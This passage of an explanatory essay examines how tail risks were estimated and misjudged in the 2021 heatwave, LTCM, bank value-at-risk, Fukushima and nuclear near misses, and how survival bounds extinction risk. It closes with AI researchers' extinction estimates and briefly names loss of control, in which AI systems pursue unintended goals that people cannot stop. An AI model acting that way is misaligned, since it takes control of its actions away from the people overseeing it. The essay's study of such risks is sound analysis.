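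A climate simulation shows that this can happen even if nothing unusual has changed. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, used 50 runs of one climate model, which together cover 8,550 years up to 2020. They picked 351 places that had temperature statistics like those of the Pacific Northwest and at least one enormous heat extreme. At each place they removed the warming trend and fitted the standard distribution to 71 years that did not include the extreme. At 64% of the places, the fit gave a zero probability to a temperature that the same simulation produced. A standard test had found nothing wrong with the fit at 350 of the 351 places. (The researchers chose places with huge extremes, so 64% is not the failure rate of such fits in general.)

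### From 300 years to 100,000

After the heatwave, Philip and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the same data:

| Treatment of the 2021 temperature | Return period in the climate of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | None, because the event is above the limit |
| Leave it out, but reject any fit that makes it impossible | At least 10,000 years |
| Include it | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

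They found none of these fully satisfying. The second fit described the years before 2021 noticeably worse than the first. The third uses all the data but may make the event look too common. They still chose the third, partly because they had chosen their area based on where people live rather than where the heat was worst. The lower bound matters to anyone planning a building to last 30 years, since a 100-year event has a 26% chance of occurring in that time and a 1,000-year event only 3%.

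*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* gives a return period of 300 to 1,000 years for the heat wave in Portland, where the airport reached 46.7 °C, 5 °C above its old record. It uses a generalized Pareto distribution with a heavy tail, which may work well near the observed temperatures but is hard to reconcile with the physical limits on heat when extrapolated far beyond them. The preprint contrasts its result with World Weather Attribution's claim that the event was "virtually impossible", but that claim applied only to a world without human-caused warming. Philip and colleagues estimated a return period of 700 years for Portland in today's climate, which falls within the preprint's range.

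McKinnon and Simpson's simulations gave a much longer return period. For each weather station, they looked for simulated places with similar kurtosis and similar skewness, a measure of how far a distribution leans towards hot extremes. For the stations with the most extreme readings, only about 6% of the matching places produced anything as extreme in 8,550 years. Dividing 0.06 by 8,550 gives a yearly probability of roughly 1 in 100,000. Scientific American's *Deadly Heat Dome Was a 1-in-10,000-Year Event* (2022) reported McKinnon's research as a 10,000-year estimate from multiple models. The published paper uses one model, and 10,000 years is closer to the length of the simulated record than to the paper's estimate for those stations.

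The estimated return period also depends on how the event is defined. Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2023), in *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America summer heatwave*, averaged temperatures over 7 or 15 days instead of using the hottest day. In a 1,000-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate, the 7-day heat near Vancouver had a return period of 333 years, which fell to 53 years after allowing for 1.2 °C of warming. Near Calgary, it was still about 1,000 years after the same adjustment. Malinina and Gillett (2024), in *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, object that earlier studies had used arbitrarily defined rectangular regions.

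Some of these differences may come from choosing the most surprising place on Earth to study after the event. McKinnon and Simpson assume that the world has about 30 regions with independent weather. If each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of such heat per year, the chance of seeing it somewhere in a century would be 3%. That rises to 26% if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and to 95% if it is 1 in 1,000. According to CTV News' *Western Canada's 2021 heat waves among most extreme on record, study shows*, five other heatwaves since the 1960s were more extreme relative to local summers. Counting 2021, that makes six events in about 60 years across 30 regions, or one per region every 300 years. This is only a rough check, since the studies measured extremity differently, but it suggests that 100,000 years is too long.

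### Had the process changed?

All these estimates assume that warming shifts temperatures without changing much else. *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully*, an article from the US climate agency NOAA, has "hopefully" in its title because warming might have started an unknown process that amplifies heat. If so, the true return period could be, for example, 50 years.

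There is little evidence for this so far. McKinnon and Simpson checked whether, before 2021, the hottest days at 69 stations had been warming faster than ordinary summer days, and found no significant difference. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes the heatwave as a combination of familiar ingredients, including clear skies near the summer solstice, sinking air and wind blowing from land to sea. Several of these were exceptionally strong, with record temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere. Such a rare combination is more consistent with a record too short to include a similar event than with a new process, though one event cannot rule out either explanation.

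Stations whose past temperatures were more skewed towards hot extremes tended to have larger anomalies in 2021, with a correlation of 0.76. The earlier data therefore helped predict where the heat would be most exceptional, but not when it would come. Weather forecasters predicted the temperatures well several days ahead, which gave the authorities some time to prepare.

### Learning from neighbouring stations

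The standard method analyses each weather station, or one regional average, separately. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, instead fitted 438 stations in the US Pacific Northwest together, using data from 1950 to 2020. Their full model assumes nearby stations have similar climates and accounts for the way one heatwave affects many stations at once. It also includes drought, El Niño and the growth of cities.

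Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, applied similar models to 7,992 stations around the world. They withheld 1,541 real but unprecedented yearly maxima, each at least four standard deviations above typical maxima at its station. They then tested whether each was "very likely" (at least 90% probability) to fall within the estimated limit.

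| Model | Northwest stations that exceeded their limit in 2021 | Unprecedented maxima worldwide very likely within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each station alone, greenhouse gases only | 38.1% | 16.2% |
| Each station alone, more climate variables | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Neighbours have similar climates | 10.3% | 93.9% |
| Neighbours also share heatwaves | 3.4% | 85.7% |

The last model's limits covered over 96% of the 2021 station highs in the Northwest, but the researchers built it after the heatwave, when they already knew those highs. Leaving out the growth of cities raised the share of stations above their limits from 3.4% to 9.4%. Coverage alone also doesn't show that a limit is useful, since a limit of 100 °C would cover every heatwave.

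Risser and colleagues address this with a score that is higher when a model gave high probability to what happened. The full model scored best on the withheld extremes, but the simplest one fitted the ordinary years better, and a score based only on extremes favours models that predict many of them. The test also puts the single-station fits at a disadvantage, because removing a station's most extreme readings makes its tail look thinner. The jump from 11.8% to 93.9% is still too large to dismiss, and it comes from the modest assumption that neighbouring stations have similar climates.

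When each station was treated separately, 406 of the 1,541 maxima were "impossible" in both the 1901 and 2022 climates, compared with 51 under the full model. Of the unprecedented readings, 342 date from 1936 alone, though such readings appear to have become more frequent since about 1960. Thompson, Mitchell and colleagues found in *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves* that the temperature record was exceptional in 31% of the regions they examined.

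The tail estimates therefore failed in 2021 mainly because there was too little data, and using a model that left out data from nearby stations made the problem worse. Hydrologists and statisticians had for decades used a better method, which combines records from similar sites. That method would have been less likely to rule out the heatwave, but it could not have given a precise return period.

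### Long-Term Capital Management

Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, were partners in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The fund bet mainly that the prices of similar assets would move closer together. The profit on each bet was small, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998, it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and $125 billion of assets.

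The fund expected its daily results to have a standard deviation of about $45 million. If each day's result is independent, the result for a month of 21 trading days has a standard deviation of $45 million × √21, or $206 million. In August 1998, when Russia defaulted on some of its debt, the fund lost about $1.7 billion, more than eight standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 1.6 quadrillion years. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 financial firms to take over the fund for $3.6 billion.

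A fatter tail would have explained only part of the loss. Under a Student's t distribution with an exponent of 3 and the same standard deviation, such a month would still occur only about once in 230 years. The larger mistake was to assume that volatility and correlations would stay the same. Other firms had copied the fund's trades, and when they all sold, bets that had seemed unrelated lost money together. The fund's own size also contributed to the change in volatility and correlations.

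The bank capital rules of the time would not have exposed this. They required capital of roughly three times the ten-day 99% value at risk (VaR), or about $1 billion for this fund, which was less than a quarter of the capital it had. But better methods were available. Mandelbrot had published his work on fat tails 35 years earlier, and a stress test could have shown what would happen if everyone with the same positions tried to sell. The fund's lenders could also have demanded more collateral without estimating any probability.

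### Value at risk in 2007 and 2008

Banks' VaR figures are a more systematic test, because banks compare them with results every trading day. Their annual reports give these counts of days on which losses exceeded VaR:

| Bank and year | Confidence level | Expected days | Actual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2006 | 99% | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| UBS, 2007 | 99% | 2 or 3 | 29 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2007 | 99% | 2 or 3 | 12 |
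| Deutsche Bank, 2008 | 99% | 2 or 3 | 35 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2007 | 95% | 12 or 13 | 10 |

If the UBS model had been correct and its daily results independent, the chance of 29 or more such days would have been less than 1 in 10^20. There were no such days in 2006, but that was weak evidence that the model was correct, since a correct model has an 8% chance of producing none in a year and an overcautious one has a higher chance.

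UBS lost $18.7 billion on US mortgage investments in 2007. It later told shareholders that its traders had bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses on some of these securities, and that the VaR calculation then treated the securities as fully hedged. More years of the same data would not have corrected this error. The bank also relied on five years of price history from a period when house prices were mostly rising, so the poor model and the changing housing market made each other's effects worse.

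Goldman's count was close to the expected number, but some of the hedge funds it managed did badly. In August 2007, Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, one such fall has a probability of about 3 in 10^138. With 250 trading days a year, it would happen about once in 10^135 years, while the universe is about 10^10 years old.

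A power law with exponent 3 makes the remark much less absurd, though still not believable. If a three-deviation fall happens once a year, a 25-deviation fall happens about once in 580 years, and several in a row remain extremely unlikely. The standard deviation must have been out of date. If it had risen fivefold, a 25-deviation fall would have been a five-deviation one, which happens about once in five years on the same assumptions. Many funds that used computer models to choose shares held similar positions and were selling them at the same time.

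By the late 1990s, researchers had shown how to adjust value at risk (VaR) quickly when markets become more volatile. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń at the Federal Reserve later found that the VaR figures of five large US banks had been too high before the financial crisis and too low during it, and that a standard model of changing volatility would have done better in both periods. But such a model reacts to losses after they begin, and it cannot account for a risk that a bank has left out of its data.

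Some firms limited their losses in other ways. Goldman's managers noticed in December 2006 that the mortgage desk had lost money for about ten days in a row, and they reduced the firm's exposure. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the clearing house LCH.Clearnet had to handle $9 trillion of the bank's interest rate swaps, measured by the sums on which the payments were based. It needed only about a third of Lehman's margin, the money the bank had deposited to cover extreme losses while the clearing house closed its positions.

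### Tohoku and Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the Tohoku region of north-east Japan. Official assessors had divided the fault into segments and expected each to produce earthquakes of up to about magnitude 8, based mostly on a few centuries of records. Instead, several segments broke together and released about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8 earthquake.

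Worldwide, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step in magnitude, while their energy grows 32-fold. Energy therefore has a tail exponent of about 0.67 up to some maximum size, and the expected damage depends heavily on that maximum. Seismologists once thought that only certain kinds of subduction zone, where one plate slides under another, could produce magnitude 9 earthquakes. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake occurred in a zone that did not fit this theory, and some researchers then argued that no long subduction zone could be ruled out. After the Tohoku earthquake, Yan Kagan and David Jackson used worldwide data to estimate that a magnitude 9 earthquake should strike that region every 300 to 400 years.

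The tsunami did the worst damage at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its operator, TEPCO, had originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached about 14 to 15 metres. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

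TEPCO had already seen much higher estimates. In 2002, a government committee put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake somewhere along the offshore trench at about 20% over 30 years. When TEPCO's engineers applied that assessment to the plant in 2008, they calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried several kilometres inland. The company asked for further study instead of building new defences. The failure came from a short record, a model that assumed small, separate ruptures, and the decision to wait, not from a change in the fault's behaviour.

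Two other plants on the same coast show that a better decision was possible. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres. In the late 1960s, Tohoku Electric calculated a likely maximum of only about 3 metres, but its planners took account of the tsunami of 869 and built the plant at 14.8 metres. The ground sank about a metre during the earthquake, but the reactors stayed just above the water.

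At the Tokai plant, further south, the operator had responded to a new regional assessment by raising the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing one part of the wall, so water disabled one pump and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The other two kept running, and the operators cooled the reactor safely.

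## What survival so far shows about the risk of extinction

After the 2021 heatwave and the Tohoku earthquake, researchers could compare earlier estimates with what had happened. Nobody would be left to do that after human extinction, so any record people can study contains no human extinctions. Such a record still rules out some levels of risk, because people would probably not have survived this long if the danger had been very high. How much it rules out depends on how long the record is and whether the danger has stayed the same.

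### The rule of three

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a period of 81 years. If each year carried the same independent chance p of wartime use, the chance of 81 years without it would be (1 − p)^81. That is 44% for a yearly risk of 1%, 19% for 2% and 5% for about 3.6%. The rule of three approximates the 3.6% figure. If an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 81 years the rule gives 3.7%.

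This limit is weak, because a yearly risk of 3.7% would still make wartime use about 98% likely within a century. The same record is also compatible with a risk close to zero. The 95% means only that a higher constant risk would have produced such a long run without wartime use less than 5% of the time. If the risk has varied, the limit applies to its average, so the risk in 1962 could have been far above 3.7%, and this year's could be too. The rule is almost useless for a new technology, since ten years without a disaster only bring the limit down to 26% a year.

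### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Natural hazards have a much longer record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). It compares this with the chance under a rate so low that survival was almost certain. It then sets an upper bound with modest confidence at the rate that makes survival a tenth as likely, and a near-certain bound at the rate that makes it a millionth as likely.

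| Start of the record | Length | Modest bound on yearly risk | Near-certain bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bounds cover all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. Other evidence is consistent with them. Fossils suggest that a typical species of early human or close relative lasted between 600,000 and 1,000,000 years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. One recent estimate puts volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, which is close to the near-certain bound for the shortest record. But people in South Africa survived a much larger eruption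 74,000 years ago, so most such eruptions cannot be deadly enough to end the species.

This reasoning does not apply to dangers that our ancestors did not face. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the lower of those odds implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times the most cautious bound on the yearly risk from natural causes. Some risks combine natural and human causes, as when air travel spreads a natural disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have raised the extinction risk from natural diseases by a factor of at least 14, and perhaps 870, for it to reach 1 in 1,000 per year.

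The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, or about 1 in 7,800 a year over the 78 years from 2022. Given the bounds, natural hazards alone can't plausibly account for that, so most of the estimated risk has to come from human activity.

The doomsday argument uses the same 200,000 years but treats the present as a random moment in humanity's whole history, past and future. On that assumption, there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last fortieth of that history, and so a 97.5% chance that humanity will last at least another 5,100 years. Other versions count people instead of years, and one gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They scored such arguments very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty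 and usefulness, but thought they may help people choose a starting probability when there is little evidence to update it.

### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who studies the past has to be alive, so nobody can find their own species' extinction in the historical record, however dangerous their world has been. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

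If 1,000 planets each had a one in two chance of an eruption, and one in ten eruptions left survivors, about 500 planets would have no eruption and another 50 would have one that their inhabitants survived. Of these 550 inhabited planets, only one in eleven would have an eruption in its past, though the true chance was 5.5 times higher. If eruptions always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They expect this bias to affect estimates that rely on Earth's own record, such as those for asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Estimating the impact risk by counting the asteroids now in orbit avoids the bias.

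Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether their bounds on the extinction rate are undermined by the fact that only a species that has survived can study its past. If becoming able to study fossils depends on a chance step, such as the development of language, the bounds loosen by a factor of less than two. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that reached that stage would have done so quickly and would have a short history. The bounds fail only if the process takes a nearly fixed time, such as 195,000 years. They consider this implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

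### Why survival is still evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) thinks no correction is needed, because a real observer knows the record and wants to infer the danger from it. In the example of the planets, the danger is already known, and the question is how often survivors find an eruption in their record.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet know that 10% of eruptions are survivable, and find that one eruption occurred in eleven periods. At first, they consider it equally likely that the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven.

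| | Chance is 1 in 2 | Chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row on its own favours the dangerous hypothesis by about four to one, which is the shadow, but survival favours the safer one by about 280 to one. Together they favour the safer hypothesis by 72 to one, exactly as if someone had tossed a coin eleven times and seen one head. Thomas calls looking only at the second row base-rate neglect, because it leaves out what survival has already shown. He adds that a Martian watching Earth would plainly count Earth's survival as evidence. People on Earth know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should reach the same conclusion.

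Defenders of the anthropic shadow would remove the first row, since nobody could have observed their own extinction. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) still lists as open whether the existence of life is evidence or something to take for granted from the start. A thought experiment in the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* shows a problem with taking survival for granted. You play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If surviving the first round is no evidence about which gun you have, you should not mind switching guns for the second. But your chance of surviving both rounds is about 50% if you plan to keep the same gun and about 0.1% if you plan to switch.

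The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets. Some will then survive even if the danger is high, so it is not surprising that someone somewhere has survived. But according to the post, this argument works only for people who compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their planet's history, and it is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) study the related question of how common life is. They find that when reasoners condition on everything they know, the choice of comparison group makes no substantive difference as long as the group is large enough.

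Thomas has the stronger case, and the bounds on the risk of natural extinction hold on either view unless observers need a nearly fixed time to evolve. *A pin and a balloon*, another forum post, suggests that a world with a lucky past may be much more fragile than it looks, like a used car that has run 300,000 miles. This is a weak argument for high risk if we are only guessing that the past was lucky. But surviving eruptions and ice ages is also weak evidence that civilisation would survive a new and quite different danger.

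### What nuclear near misses add

Nuclear weapons have nearly been used by mistake several times. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

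Counting such incidents does not by itself improve the estimate. Suppose there have been 20 serious incidents in 81 years and none led to war. By the rule of three, the chance that an incident leads to war is at most 3/20. Multiplying this by the yearly rate of 20/81 gives an upper limit of 3/81 per year, which is 3.7% again because the number of incidents cancels out.

To learn more, an analyst has to judge how close each incident came. If three independent safeguards stood between each alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of a launch per alarm is 1 in 1,000 and the yearly risk is about 1 in 4,000. If the safeguards tend to fail together, because officers in a crisis expect an attack, the chance per alarm might be 1 in 100 and the yearly risk about 1 in 400. The analyst can rarely tell from the incidents which figure is closer to the truth.

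Martin Hellman, an engineer, made an estimate of this kind by multiplying the probabilities of four steps leading to nuclear war through a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Such estimates are easy to get wrong. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, recalls that Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination in 2015 by assuming six hurdles with a 50% chance of passing each. A candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next, so the true chance was probably much higher. The risk of war is likewise higher if the failure of one safeguard makes the next more likely to fail.

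An older dispute concerns whether organisations can keep safeguards independent. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which handle dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training and leaders who put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread too fast for operators to stop them.

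The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more support for Perrow's. Backups sometimes created new dangers. The US kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the radar was lost, commanders could check whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a real attack. Fixing one fault did not prevent others. The US moved its software tests off the live warning system after 1979, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused new false alarms.

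Defenders of the reliability view can point out that officers checked other sensors in 1979 and 1980 and found no missiles, so the backups worked. Both theories predict that disasters will be rare, so a few decades without an accidental war don't show which is right. Sagan's evidence is a good reason to distrust calculations that multiply small failure rates as if the failures were independent, but it doesn't show whether to expect an accidental war once a century or once in ten thousand years.

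### Extending the curve to everyone

Another approach is to fit a curve to smaller disasters and extend it to extinction. titotal did this with a power law that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. The extrapolation gave a 3 in a billion chance that an attack would kill everyone within 50 years, but titotal advises against taking the number seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covers another seven, over which an error of 0.5 in the tail exponent changes the probability by a factor of about 3,000. The fitted exponent also varied widely over the period of the data.

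The power laws fitted to wars and epidemics are extrapolated less far, but they have the same problem. Extinction also requires more than a very large death toll. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. Data on smaller disasters don't measure the chance of that last step from mass death to extinction.

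Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and earthquakes, objects to such extrapolation for another reason. He argues that the largest events often come from a different mechanism, which makes them more frequent than the curve for smaller events implies. In 2009 he named them dragon kings. His examples include Paris, which is far larger than you would expect from the sizes of other French cities, and stock-market crashes in which investors' selling drives more selling. Because such events build up through feedback, Sornette thinks some of them give warning signs, unlike Taleb's Black Swans.

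Suppose the curve for ordinary disasters implies a disaster above a certain size every 10,000 years, while a runaway process produces one every 500 years. The true risk is 21 times what the curve implies. There is an 82% chance that a century of data will include no disaster from the runaway process, in which case the curve will seem to fit perfectly.

Dragon kings are hard to tell from ordinary extremes. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that the largest observation is more than ten times the second largest is 10^(−α). At the exponent of about 0.6 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for both wars and epidemics, that chance is 25%, so a single enormous event is weak evidence of a separate mechanism. Sornette's case is strongest where researchers can identify the feedback. A different mechanism can also make the largest events rarer than the curve implies, for example if an epidemic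 has infected everyone it can reach. The curve contains no information about the mechanisms that could cause extinction, so researchers have to study them directly.

Even then, estimates can be far apart. According to Beard and colleagues, two research groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues find no single best method, but recommend wider use of structured expert elicitation, in which specialists give estimates, compare their reasons and revise. They also complain that people who study existential risk keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

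### When the calculation may be wrong

A very small calculated risk raises a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is right. Suppose this chance is one in a billion.

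| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

In the first three rows, almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a smaller calculated risk would make almost no difference. If the calculated risk were 10% instead of one in a billion, the possibility of a mistake would hardly matter.

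Serious mistakes are not rare. A statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues implies that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

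Their main example is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had a chance below 2 in a billion per year of producing a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

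Ord and colleagues also report an actual flaw in the safety case, which relied on the survival of the Earth and the Moon under constant bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers would find that their planet had survived in any case. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Thomas's argument implies that this correction was mistaken, because Earth's survival does count as evidence. If he is right, Ord and colleagues chose a poor example, but the episode still shows that experts can disagree for years about a step that such a calculation depends on.

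Most of the concern about the Large Hadron Collider was about black holes. Physicists published no probability of disaster, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than 10^(−40). Ord and colleagues calculated how low the probability would have to be to keep expected deaths within an acceptable limit. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires a probability below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for further analysis before the machine started.

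That last probability is the weak point of their case. Even if the safety argument were flawed, black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly to cause a disaster. If each step had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all four would be 0.01%, well within the limit. But physicists would be relying partly on the same theories they had just supposed might be wrong, so the steps may not be independent.

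The physicists' safety case was stronger than a single calculation because it combined several arguments. Theory implies that small black holes evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

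Some critics think this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's risk estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

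## Tail reasoning applied to artificial intelligence

Physicists thought it almost impossible that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, but many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think there is a chance of several per cent or more that their own field will end humanity or permanently take away its power. Their main fear is loss of control, in which people cannot stop more capable AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody intended. People on both sides of the debate borrow arguments from the study of floods, market crashes and wars, but only some of these arguments apply to AI.

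### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 10% replied. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

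People often leave out part of the question when they quote the answer. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI with current methods, describes the median answer as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

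The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that machines could automate every occupation only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Nobody knows whether the 90% who did not reply are less worried. Who takes part can matter a great deal. For example, the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the event began.

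Individual estimates are higher still, but they don't all describe the same event. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". When a Swedish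 newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematicians put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

A 10% risk is too large to count as a remote tail, and ordinary reasoning about risk justifies taking it seriously. Anyone who wants to dismiss the AI researchers has to argue that their estimates are wrong or meaningless.

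### What carries over from floods and markets

A clean record is weak evidence that AI is safe, as it is for a bank that earns small profits until it suffers a huge loss. It is even weaker evidence if the danger grows. If the first generation of a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that chance triples with each generation, the first five generations have a 98.8% chance of causing none. The sixth has a 2.4% chance of causing one, about twice that of the first five combined.

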